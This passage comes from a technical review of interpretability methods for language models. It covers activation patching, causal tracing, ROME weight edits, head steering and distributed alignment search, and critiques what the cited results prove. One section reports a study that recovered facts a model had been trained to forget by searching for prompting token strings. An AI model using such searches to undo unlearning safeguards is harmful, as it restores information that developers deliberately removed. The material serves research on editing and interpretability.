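They then replaced the activations of the five layers that changed most, and of the five that changed least, with those from runs without a system prompt. They measured how this altered the share of output lines that looked like code on ten separate coding queries. A model passed if patching the most-changed layers altered the share by over 0.01 more than patching the least-changed ones. Sixteen of the 17 models passed, and Usama and Chang conclude that the most-changed layers mediate the change in behaviour.

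A margin of 0.01 is very small. If each response has 20 lines, it equals one line in every five responses. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the result. If each model had an even chance of passing, at least 16 of 17 would pass only about once in 7,000 attempts. In the three largest models, the share changed by more than 0.42 for the most-changed layers and by less than 0.03 for the others.

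More seriously, almost any network should pass this test. If the system prompt barely changed a layer's activations, the patch usually replaces them with very similar ones, so it should have little effect. (This isn't guaranteed, because CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so activations can differ even when their CKA similarity is high.) The test shows that undoing a large change has a larger effect than undoing a small one, but not that the most-changed layers have a special role.

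The depth of the affected layers makes the comparison even less informative. In several families, including Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and Qwen (except its largest model), the steepest change came in the last 6 per cent of the network. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, only one of 28 layers changed enough to count as affected, and it was probably one of the last two. SmolLM2-1.7B was the only model to fail, which Usama and Chang attribute to its small number of affected layers. But it had one affected layer, the same number as Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which passed.

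A fairer comparison would match the two groups of layers for depth and the size of the change the patch makes. Coding queries also provide little evidence about safety instructions, which are central to the paper's conclusions.

### When a paper reports the best layer

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied models that had learned contradictory facts. They trained four models on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers. They then replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with its output on a prompt about someone else, for whom the model gave the desired answer. These are the best layers and the percentage of cases in which the patch switched the model to that answer:

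| Model | Layers (numbered from 0) | Best layer | Switched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 43 | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 14 | 72.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 28 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 33 | 62.6% |

Chance adds little to these figures. Each comes from about 500 cases, so the standard error is about 2 points, and searching all the layers would add at most about 5 points. An error of that size could matter when comparing methods, such as this patch in GPT2-XL (23.5 per cent) and a patch from a model without the contradictions (21.4 per cent).

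Pham and colleagues conclude that conflicts arise in the last few layers. They replaced only one attention layer's output, so the last-layer algebra does not guarantee this result. But a late attention layer may add the donor's answer almost directly to the logits, with few later blocks to counteract it. The best layer would then be late even if the model had processed the conflict much earlier.

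They also cite an analysis that applies the unembedding at each layer and measures how uncertain the resulting prediction is. In GPT2-XL, models with and without contradictory facts looked alike until layer 40, after which only the model with contradictions became less certain. If that model divides its probability between two answers, the difference has to appear by the last layer, so the informative finding is how late it appears. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this method is less reliable in earlier layers.

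The full curve across layers would be more useful than its highest point. A peak at layer 28 followed by a clear fall would suggest that this layer does something specific, whereas a steady rise followed by a plateau would not. The best layer can also depend on the data. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with real-world facts, using donors from models without the contradictions. In Qwen3-4B, the best layer for the invented biographies was 35, the last one. On the real-world facts, intervening at that layer switched only 14.6 per cent of answers, compared with 27.4 per cent at layer 33.

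Reporting the best result can also make a test stricter, when the paper is arguing that an effect doesn't exist. Pham and colleagues argued that no circuit handles all conflicts. To look for one, they selected attention heads that contributed strongly in at least a certain share of cases. They tried shares from 50 to 80 per cent and reported the result most favourable to such a circuit, which came from 50 per cent, the setting that included the most heads. Even then, patching these heads switched at most 29 per cent of answers about real-world facts.

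### One rule for every model

A researcher can avoid searching for a layer by fixing it in advance, for example at 60 per cent of the network's depth. If the best depth is likely to vary between models, the researcher can instead decide in advance how to choose the layer, which intervention strengths to try, and what result will count as success.

Xun (2026) took this approach in *Lagged Coupling*, which studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in its training. For every combination of model, training stage and task, Xun trained a probe to read the answer from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction at the same site. Before collecting the main data, Xun fixed the intervention strengths, the criteria for success and the rule for choosing the site. Xun compared each effect with those of random directions of the same length at the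 same site.

The probes worked almost perfectly from the first training stage, but steering along their directions usually had no clear effect. Xun reports all 48 combinations of model and training stage, and in 43 of them the effect was within 2 standard deviations of the average for random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, all from the first 2,000 training steps. The only clear success was the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, with an effect 2.49 standard deviations above the average.

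If that success had been the only result published, it would have looked like evidence that steering works in a large model. But the highest of 48 independent results with no real effect would average about 2.2, and at least one would reach 2.49 about a quarter of the time. The effect was also positive on the development data, at 2.04, so an unusual set of test prompts is a less likely explanation. But both measurements used the same direction in the same model, so the direction itself may have worked by chance. Xun draws no conclusion from this result about when steering works.

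A rule fixed in advance can still lead to a poor site or strengths that are too low. Xun's standard edit had a length of 1, much shorter than a typical residual-stream vector, and never changed the logit gap between the answer and its closest alternative by more than 0.016. Xun found no effect at the other planned strengths either. The 43 null results are good evidence against steering with these directions at these sites and strengths, but a direction chosen for its effect on the output might still work.

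## What causal tracing and model editing showed about location

Several research groups have tested a claim about where language models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that feedforward blocks in the middle layers retrieve a fact at the last token of the subject's name. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", these blocks would look up "Seattle" at the end of "Needle", and attention in later layers would carry it to the final position. Meng and colleagues supported the claim by patching activations and then by rewriting the model's weights, but both kinds of evidence turned out to be weaker than they seemed.

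### How causal tracing works

Their patching method, causal tracing, needs only one prompt. The donor run is an ordinary run. The recipient run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The researcher then repeats the noised run, restores the original activation at one layer and position, and records how far the right answer's probability recovers:

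tracing effect = probability with noise and one restored activation − probability with noise alone

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete. The noise lowered the right answer's average probability from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a loss of 18.5 points. Restoring parts of the original run had these effects:

| What they restored | Position | Layer | Points regained |
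|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten adjacent feedforward outputs | Last subject token | around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last subject token | best window | 1.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Final position | around 32 | 8.0 |
| The last residual-stream vector | Final position | last | all |

(An appendix gives a figure for the first row that implies only 6.5 points.) They restored ten blocks at a time because restoring a single block had almost no effect.

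Meng and colleagues' discovery was the early site, at the last subject token. They did not count the last row as a finding. They noted that restoring the last vector "naturally" restores the original scores, and they called the strong effects just before the prediction "unsurprising".

Part of the early effect is also unsurprising. The noise affects only the subject tokens, so restoring all of their starting vectors recovers the answer in any network. The effect therefore has to begin at the subject and end at the final position. But the architecture doesn't require it to gather at the subject's last token or stay there until layer 15, so these are real findings about GPT-2 XL. They are averages, though, and the decisive token was sometimes the subject's first, as with "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

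To test the role of the feedforward blocks more directly, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token but kept the token's feedforward outputs at their noised values. Restoring it at the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have this effect. The answer therefore seems to depend on what the feedforward blocks between those layers do. They might retrieve "Seattle", or they might only work out which landmark the tokens name, so that later layers can retrieve the city.

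### Noise, swapped subjects and windows

Zhang and Nanda repeated the feedforward experiment but, instead of adding noise, swapped the subject for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. With a swapped subject, the peak hardly stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

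The evidence for the last subject token also depends on these choices. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

| How they changed the recipient run | Ratio, by probability | Ratio, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. These sums across layers are a rough measure of factual recall because they include the first few layers, where feedforward patches have large effects in GPT-2 regardless of the task.

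Noise may produce a higher peak because it damages more than the fact under study. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". In ordinary runs, the heads that copy the right name give it 58 per cent of their attention. After a swap of names, these heads behave the same way with the roles exchanged. After noise, they give the two names 26 and 21 per cent of their attention. Restoring the outputs of the heads that normally guide them gave a patch score of 1.04 after a swap, but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task in a smaller model.

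The two methods also make different comparisons. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum still gives the model a famous landmark in a European capital. Noise removes that information too, so a restored activation can raise the probability of "Paris" just by indicating that the subject is a landmark. Neither comparison is wrong, but a peak that appears only with noise is weak evidence about where the model retrieves the specific city. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapped prompts gave the sharper peak.

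Restoring several layers together also makes the peak look more pronounced. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original study, the window's peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. If the ten-layer ratio also holds for the 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues used, the 6.6 points they recovered by restoring a window would fall to about 4.2 if each layer were restored separately and the effects added. That is about 0.4 points per layer, out of a total loss of 18.5.

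The extra effect may be real, since several layers may have to work together to raise the answer's score, and restoring one of them alone would miss that. But restoring a window also keeps noised information out of all its layers at once, which makes the patch more like the complete cuts that guarantee success. In either case the result applies to the whole window, and a ten-layer window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, a fifth of the network.

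### Writing a new fact at the traced location

Meng and colleagues then tested their claim by changing the weights. If the middle feedforward blocks store facts, a researcher should be able to replace a fact there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of a feedforward block as a lookup table. The block's neurons produce a list of activations, called the key k, and W maps it to the value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream.

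To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key at the last subject token over several contexts, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible. Finally, it changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the denominator and gives v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. If (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk is a tenth as large as (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, the subject with key k receives a tenth of the change.

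The table gives results for 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The baseline, fine-tuning, trains one layer's feedforward weights on the new fact.

| Share of cases | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer beats the old one on the edited prompt | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The same, on paraphrases | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Similar subjects keep their right answer | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

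The 100 per cent figure is weak evidence about location, because ROME chooses v\* by its effect on the answer, but the other two rows are more informative. ROME edits also worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

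They also tried to edit the late site by fine-tuning the attention weights in layer 33. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model repeated the new fact on the original prompt. But when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it still called the tower a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. This fits the view that late attention only helps to produce the word. However, the two edits differ in method as well as place, since ROME uses a purpose-built change to a feedforward matrix rather than limited fine-tuning.

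### Edits away from the traced location

Tracing and editing agreed when averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using five-layer windows. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, and a related method edits a range of early to middle layers, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

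If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13, so stronger tracing went with slightly less successful edits. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. They then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict across all the layers they tested:

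| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

The architecture probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. On average, ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. ROME makes its change at the last subject token, and no attention block follows the last layer to carry that change to the final position. An edit at the last layer can therefore hardly affect the answer unless the subject ends the prompt.

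Because scores elsewhere were high, there was also little variation for tracing to predict. At layer 6 the average score was 99 per cent, so the correlation of −0.13 describes small differences among edits that nearly all worked. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another set of facts.

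They also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing helped most with a goal that Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing, which trains the model to give the right answer even when the subject tokens are noised, as they are in causal tracing. With fine-tuning methods, tracing added about 3 points for this goal, compared with up to 1.5 for the others. The difference is too small to help anyone choose a layer. But the researchers could rule out the target answer and the direction of the change as its causes, which leaves the noised input. This fits the concern that tracing partly measures how a model behaves under noise.

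### Random attention heads with the best possible edit

Researchers draw a similar inference about location from steering experiments. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined inference-time intervention, which makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. At each selected head, it adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations on true and false answers.

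Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They scored answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Steering the 16 heads with the best probes worked much better than steering 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ over 16 random sets).

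The random heads may have failed because they received poor steering vectors, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness. The method takes its steering vectors from the same activations it uses to select the heads. If a head's activations barely separate true from false answers, the difference between the average activations for the two is mostly noise, and adding it does little.

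Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit for each set of heads. They trained the edits to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, using a method normally used to align whole models. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as the same training applied without restriction to particular heads. But trained edits at random heads often worked just as well, so the result at the selected heads did little to support the localization claim.

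Editing sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with single heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would match it, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 400.

These edits are less local than the phrase "single head" suggests. Each one adds the vector

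(a · outputs of all 32 heads in the layer) × (b, passed through the chosen head's output weights)

where a and b are trained. Only b is restricted to the chosen head. The strength of the edit can depend on every head in the layer, so it could use information about truthfulness from a head outside the selected set. Restricting a in the same way would show whether one head is really enough.

The heads with accurate probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers and don't require the model to write anything. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model knows than with what it says, but they do not consider the result rigorous evidence for this. The equal success of random heads also does not show that the selected heads carry no information about truthfulness, because a trained edit can change an answer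 even at a place that normally has little to do with that answer.

### What a successful or failed edit can prove

Hase and colleagues propose the same explanation for facts, that an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a feedforward block at layer 17 adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 then adds a vector that eventually raises the logit for "Paris" by 9, possibly along a direction that the block rarely uses. "Paris" now leads by 4, although layer 17 still adds 5 to "Seattle". The edit has succeeded without changing the stored fact, which is 11 layers away.

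A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the edit would succeed if the fact were stored elsewhere. With ROME in GPT-J, it would nearly always succeed, at least on the edited prompt. If an edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time in the layer that stores the fact and 97 per cent of the time in a layer that doesn't, its success is almost no help in telling which layer stores the fact.

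Overriding also weakens the opposite inference. If an edit can work almost anywhere, its success at a layer will not follow the tracing effect there, even if tracing has located every fact correctly. Hase and colleagues' results therefore do not refute causal tracing, as they acknowledge. In their view, tracing measures where activations carry factual information, not where changing the weights works best.

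The original hypothesis did not clearly predict a correlation for individual facts either. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle feedforward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, the best layer to edit need not be the one where training stored the fact. The near-zero correlation is therefore stronger evidence against choosing an edit layer by tracing than against the claim that the middle layers recall facts.

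But the hypothesis loses much of the support it drew from editing. Even the agreement between the average curves has another possible explanation. Restoring the vector at the last subject token, or making a ROME edit there, helps only if later attention still has to read from that token. Both should therefore become less effective in late layers, whether or not the middle blocks store facts. The experiment that froze the outputs of those blocks is better evidence for their role, but it used noise.

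### Old answers that return

If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer may still be in the network and could come back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if it works on the usual prompts but fails when certain text comes first. In one example, the researchers edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump as the president of the United States. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, the model answered "Joe Biden" again.

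Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a question like this one, a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. With the summary, the old answer returned in 55 per cent of cases after ROME edits and in 73 per cent after edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method. They included only cases in which an edit by ROME or one of two other methods had already failed in this way, so these percentages do not show how common the problem is.

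It is also uncertain whether the old fact survived in the weights, because all three openings name the old answer. In one test, the prompt repeats "Apple" ten times and then continues "Tim Cook is employed by". A model could answer "Apple" by copying it from the prompt, even if the edit had erased the original fact. A prompt that repeats the name of a third company would help distinguish copying from recall.

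To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied the final-position vector from the run with the opening text into the run without it. In later layers, the patch made the old answer more probable than the new one, a result that is guaranteed at the last layer. Patches at the last subject token were more informative. They lowered the new answer's probability throughout the early layers, but the old answer still ranked below the new one, so the edit apparently held where it was made.

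They then identified attention heads whose output, passed through the unembedding, gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent. In the ROME-edited Llama, setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The heads they examined most closely were in layers 23 to 31 of this 32-layer model. Removing late heads that directly promote an answer should make that answer less likely, so the result is weak evidence about where the heads got it. They are probably copying it if they attend to the opening text, but if they attend to the subject, the old fact may still be in the weights.

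A smaller experiment gives somewhat better evidence that knowledge survives unlearning. Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget certain famous people, then searched for strings of tokens that made it give the forgotten answers. They found such strings for 50 questions about 26 people. Removing selected components of certain attention heads lowered the answer's average probability from 54.0 to 29.0 per cent. The strings did not have to contain the answer, so the model was less obviously copying it from them, although an automated search can find strings that hint at the answer.

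### Facts in a model with known training data

Nobody knows exactly which texts taught an ordinary language model a particular fact, or which other facts depend on that fact. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoided this problem by training a six-layer model with 31 million parameters entirely on invented facts. The simplest version had 120,000 subjects, each with a random value for each of six relationships. The model learned about 95 per cent of the facts.

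Iofinova and Alistarh then compared patching with the results of editing different layers. They patched between prompts with different subjects, without adding noise. Feedforward patches at the subject had their largest effect in the first layer, which was also the best layer for ROME. The choice of layer mattered less for fine-tuning. Training any one layer was enough to change a single fact, but when they changed ten facts, training the last layers best preserved the rest of the model's knowledge. Patching at the subject did not indicate this advantage of the last layers.

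This suggests that patching can predict the best layer for an edit if the edit works in a similar way to the patch. A ROME edit and a patch at the subject both depend on later layers to carry a change from the subject to the answer. Fine-tuning can change the computation at any position, including the last one. But the model is tiny and its facts have none of the structure of natural language, so the best layers may be quite different in a large model.

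The invented facts also show how far an edit spreads. In a second version of the data, two relationships always had matching values. A ROME edit changed the first value every time, but the second changed to match in only 90 per cent of cases. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained all the weights to forget the first relationship, the model kept nearly all its knowledge of the second. It could therefore no longer give the first value, but it still had the information needed to work it out.

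A third version contained chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed where she lived, but this may be because the model did not use the chain, rather than because the edit was faulty. With these chains, the model could learn facts about only 80,000 subjects to a similar accuracy, which suggests that it memorised Mary's home separately instead of deriving it from her employer.

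### Moving weights between models

Causal tracing restores activations, so it only indirectly tests the claim about what the weights store. *Weight Patching* describes a more direct test, which uses a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The test gives both models the same input and copies the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained version into the base model. Like a patch score, the result is the share of the difference between the two models that the copied weights restore.

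*Weight Patching* measures the similarity between an activation at a chosen layer and a direction associated with following instructions, rather than the output. According to the paper, components in early layers are the likely sources of this direction, heads in the middle layers collect and pass on their signals, and later components turn the result into a response. If a middle head only collects earlier signals, copying its weights would have little effect unless training had changed the head itself.

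Part of this ordering follows from the architecture, because weights above the chosen layer cannot affect an activation at that layer. The method can therefore only find sources below it. The contrast between early and middle layers is more informative because components in both could have restored the direction.

The weights that training changed also may not hold a whole capability, since the base model may already contain most of it. Changed weights can be easier to find after a model edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that ROME adds a matrix of a very simple form, which can reveal the edited layer. That identifies where someone wrote the new fact, but not where the model stored the old one. To look for the old fact with weight patching, a researcher would need a second version of the model that had never learned which city the Space Needle is in.

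## How to test a learned direction or subspace

Many experiments use gradient descent to find a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that changes the output as predicted when the researcher patches it. This search covers far more candidates than a layer sweep, which compares a few dozen. In a vector with 4,096 entries, even a single direction has thousands of adjustable numbers, and the search tunes all of them to produce the effect that the researcher later reports. As in a layer sweep, new prompts can rule out luck, but the search may still have found a way to control the output that the network never uses by itself.

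### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that might describe how the network solves a task. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the algorithm might first record whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. The search looks for a direction that carries the recorded position:

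1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions to swap, for example one.
2. Run a donor and a recipient prompt, and express both activations in a rotated coordinate system.
3. Replace one of the recipient's coordinates with the donor's, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network more often gives the answer the algorithm would give with the donor's position and the recipient's names.

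As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training changes only the alignment and leaves the network fixed. For a single direction v of length 1, steps 2 and 3 amount to

patched vector = recipient + (v · donor − v · recipient) × v

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test cases in which the patched network gives the hypothesized algorithm's answer. For reasons explained below, a high IIA is not enough to show that the network faithfully implements that algorithm, although *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) treats it as enough.

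With suitable prompts, DAS can at least rule out a copied answer. "John and Mary went to the store, John gave" and "Mary and John went to the store, John gave" both lead to "Mary", so a patch that produces "John" can't have copied the donor's answer. But researchers still have to choose where to apply DAS. *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right location can require a separate search at each of many sites, which brings back the problem of reporting the best of many scores.

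### How a patch can switch on an unused direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a learned direction can produce the predicted answer by a route the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the donor and recipient prompts but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on later layers. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The donor's activation is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (−1, 0).

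| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | The second number switches on |

The donor's projection onto the diagonal is 0.71 and the recipient's is −0.71. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 1.41, and adds the result, (1, 1), to the recipient. This turns a difference that had no effect on later layers into a change that affects them.

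Gradient descent tends to find this diagonal if nothing better is available, because no other type of direction here improves the score. If the direction makes an angle α with the first axis, the patch adds cos α × sin α times the difference in the first number to the second number. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half.

### A direction in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model using the task with John and Mary. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (numbered from 0) that write the position of the repeated name to the final token. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use that position to copy the other name. The feedforward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Its output matrix turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304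 dimensions of the activation space are disconnected.

They trained one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then split each into a connected and a disconnected part. For the residual stream, "connected" means readable by three of the heads that copy names, because every direction there is connected to something above it. The middle column gives the average share of the right name's logit lead that each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name leads on average.

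| Patch | Share of lead removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

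In the feedforward block, patching the learned direction removes almost half of the lead, but patching the whole block slightly increases the lead. The disconnected part has no effect by itself, but most of the direction's effect disappears without it. This is the same pattern as in the two-number example. The residual-stream direction behaves much more like a real signal. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the attention of the name-copying heads, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

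Held-out data did not expose the problem, even though the test prompts used new names, objects and places and a new sentence template. Makelov and colleagues learned more from a control in which they gave the block random weights, trained a direction in its neurons and patched along that direction. They then added the resulting change in the random block's output to the real block's output. This had an even larger effect than the original patch, so the direction seems to exist because of the block's position in the network rather than anything the block learned.

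Another possible explanation is that the trained block might contain two real position signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their argument predicts a similar direction in every feedforward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those blocks contained cancelling signals.

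### Facts and rank-one edits

In the same paper, Makelov and colleagues also applied DAS to facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in a feedforward block so that patching along it would replace one answer with the other. This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole block had little effect.

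This resembles a ROME edit, which adds abᵀ to the block's output matrix W. Mathematicians call such a change rank-one because it can only add multiples of a single vector, a. If x lists the activations of the block's neurons, the two methods add the following to its output:

edit: (b · x) × a

patch: (v · donor − v · recipient) × Wv

In both a ROME edit and a patch along v, a single number sets the strength of a fixed output vector. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits by letting v have any length and replacing the donor's value in the patch with zero. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions had very similar effects. Without the disconnected part of v, the patch achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

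This may explain why ROME works at layers where causal tracing does not place the fact, as Hase and colleagues found. The edit can create a path through almost any feedforward block between the subject and the answer, whether or not that block stores the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They mainly argue that an obviously good explanation can fail the same test. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which always equals x.

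Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Patching the third number makes the output 5, and both groups regard this as the good explanation, since the third number carries the signal. The supposed illusion is that patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers also makes the output 5, because the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1).

Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the good direction, (0, 0, 1). The output depends only on the combination (0, 2, 1), so the good direction splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so the good direction would also count as an illusion.

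The 20 per cent figure arises because the connected part has a length of 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part. Rescaling makes the patch give exactly 5, which removes the discrepancy, although they expected it to make the discrepancy larger. With a single output, the supposedly illusory direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it also gives 5 and passes the test. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

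Their general point doesn't depend on the toy network. Earlier layers determine how activations vary from prompt to prompt, and this variation need not line up exactly with what later layers read. A faithful direction will therefore usually have some disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that, after a rotation of the toy network's coordinates, the illusory direction takes the role of the good one. They answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix components that do different jobs, such as feedforward blocks and the residual stream. The distinction between illusory and good directions therefore depends partly on a judgement about which components are the right units for an explanation.

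Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments, arguing that an IIA of 4.2 per cent means DAS found nothing in the feedforward block, and that the share of the lead removed can exaggerate a tiny change. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, its lead in logits halves. But in GPT-2 Small the lead averages about 3.5 logits, so removing 47 per cent of it cuts the right name's odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one block. Still, a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected this direction from the start.

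Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the algorithm under test was little more than "return the donor's answer", which many directions could satisfy. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS as its developers recommend using it, but the comparison with ROME still holds because ROME also changes one fact at a time.

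The two groups agree about most of the facts on GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the IIA was about 11 per cent just before layer 8 and 48 per cent at that layer's attention output, so attention evidently supplies much of the position signal. The IIA was 4 per cent in the feedforward neurons and about 70 per cent in the residual stream after the layer. Neither group thinks the feedforward block supplies the signal, and both expect directions like the disputed one to be common. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

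Comparing the result with a patch of the whole component is more useful for judging an experiment than calling the result an "illusion". Patching the whole component gives it a state it had in the donor run. If that has no effect, the component as a whole does not carry the difference between the two prompts, even if patching one direction inside it changes the output.

### Activations that never occur naturally

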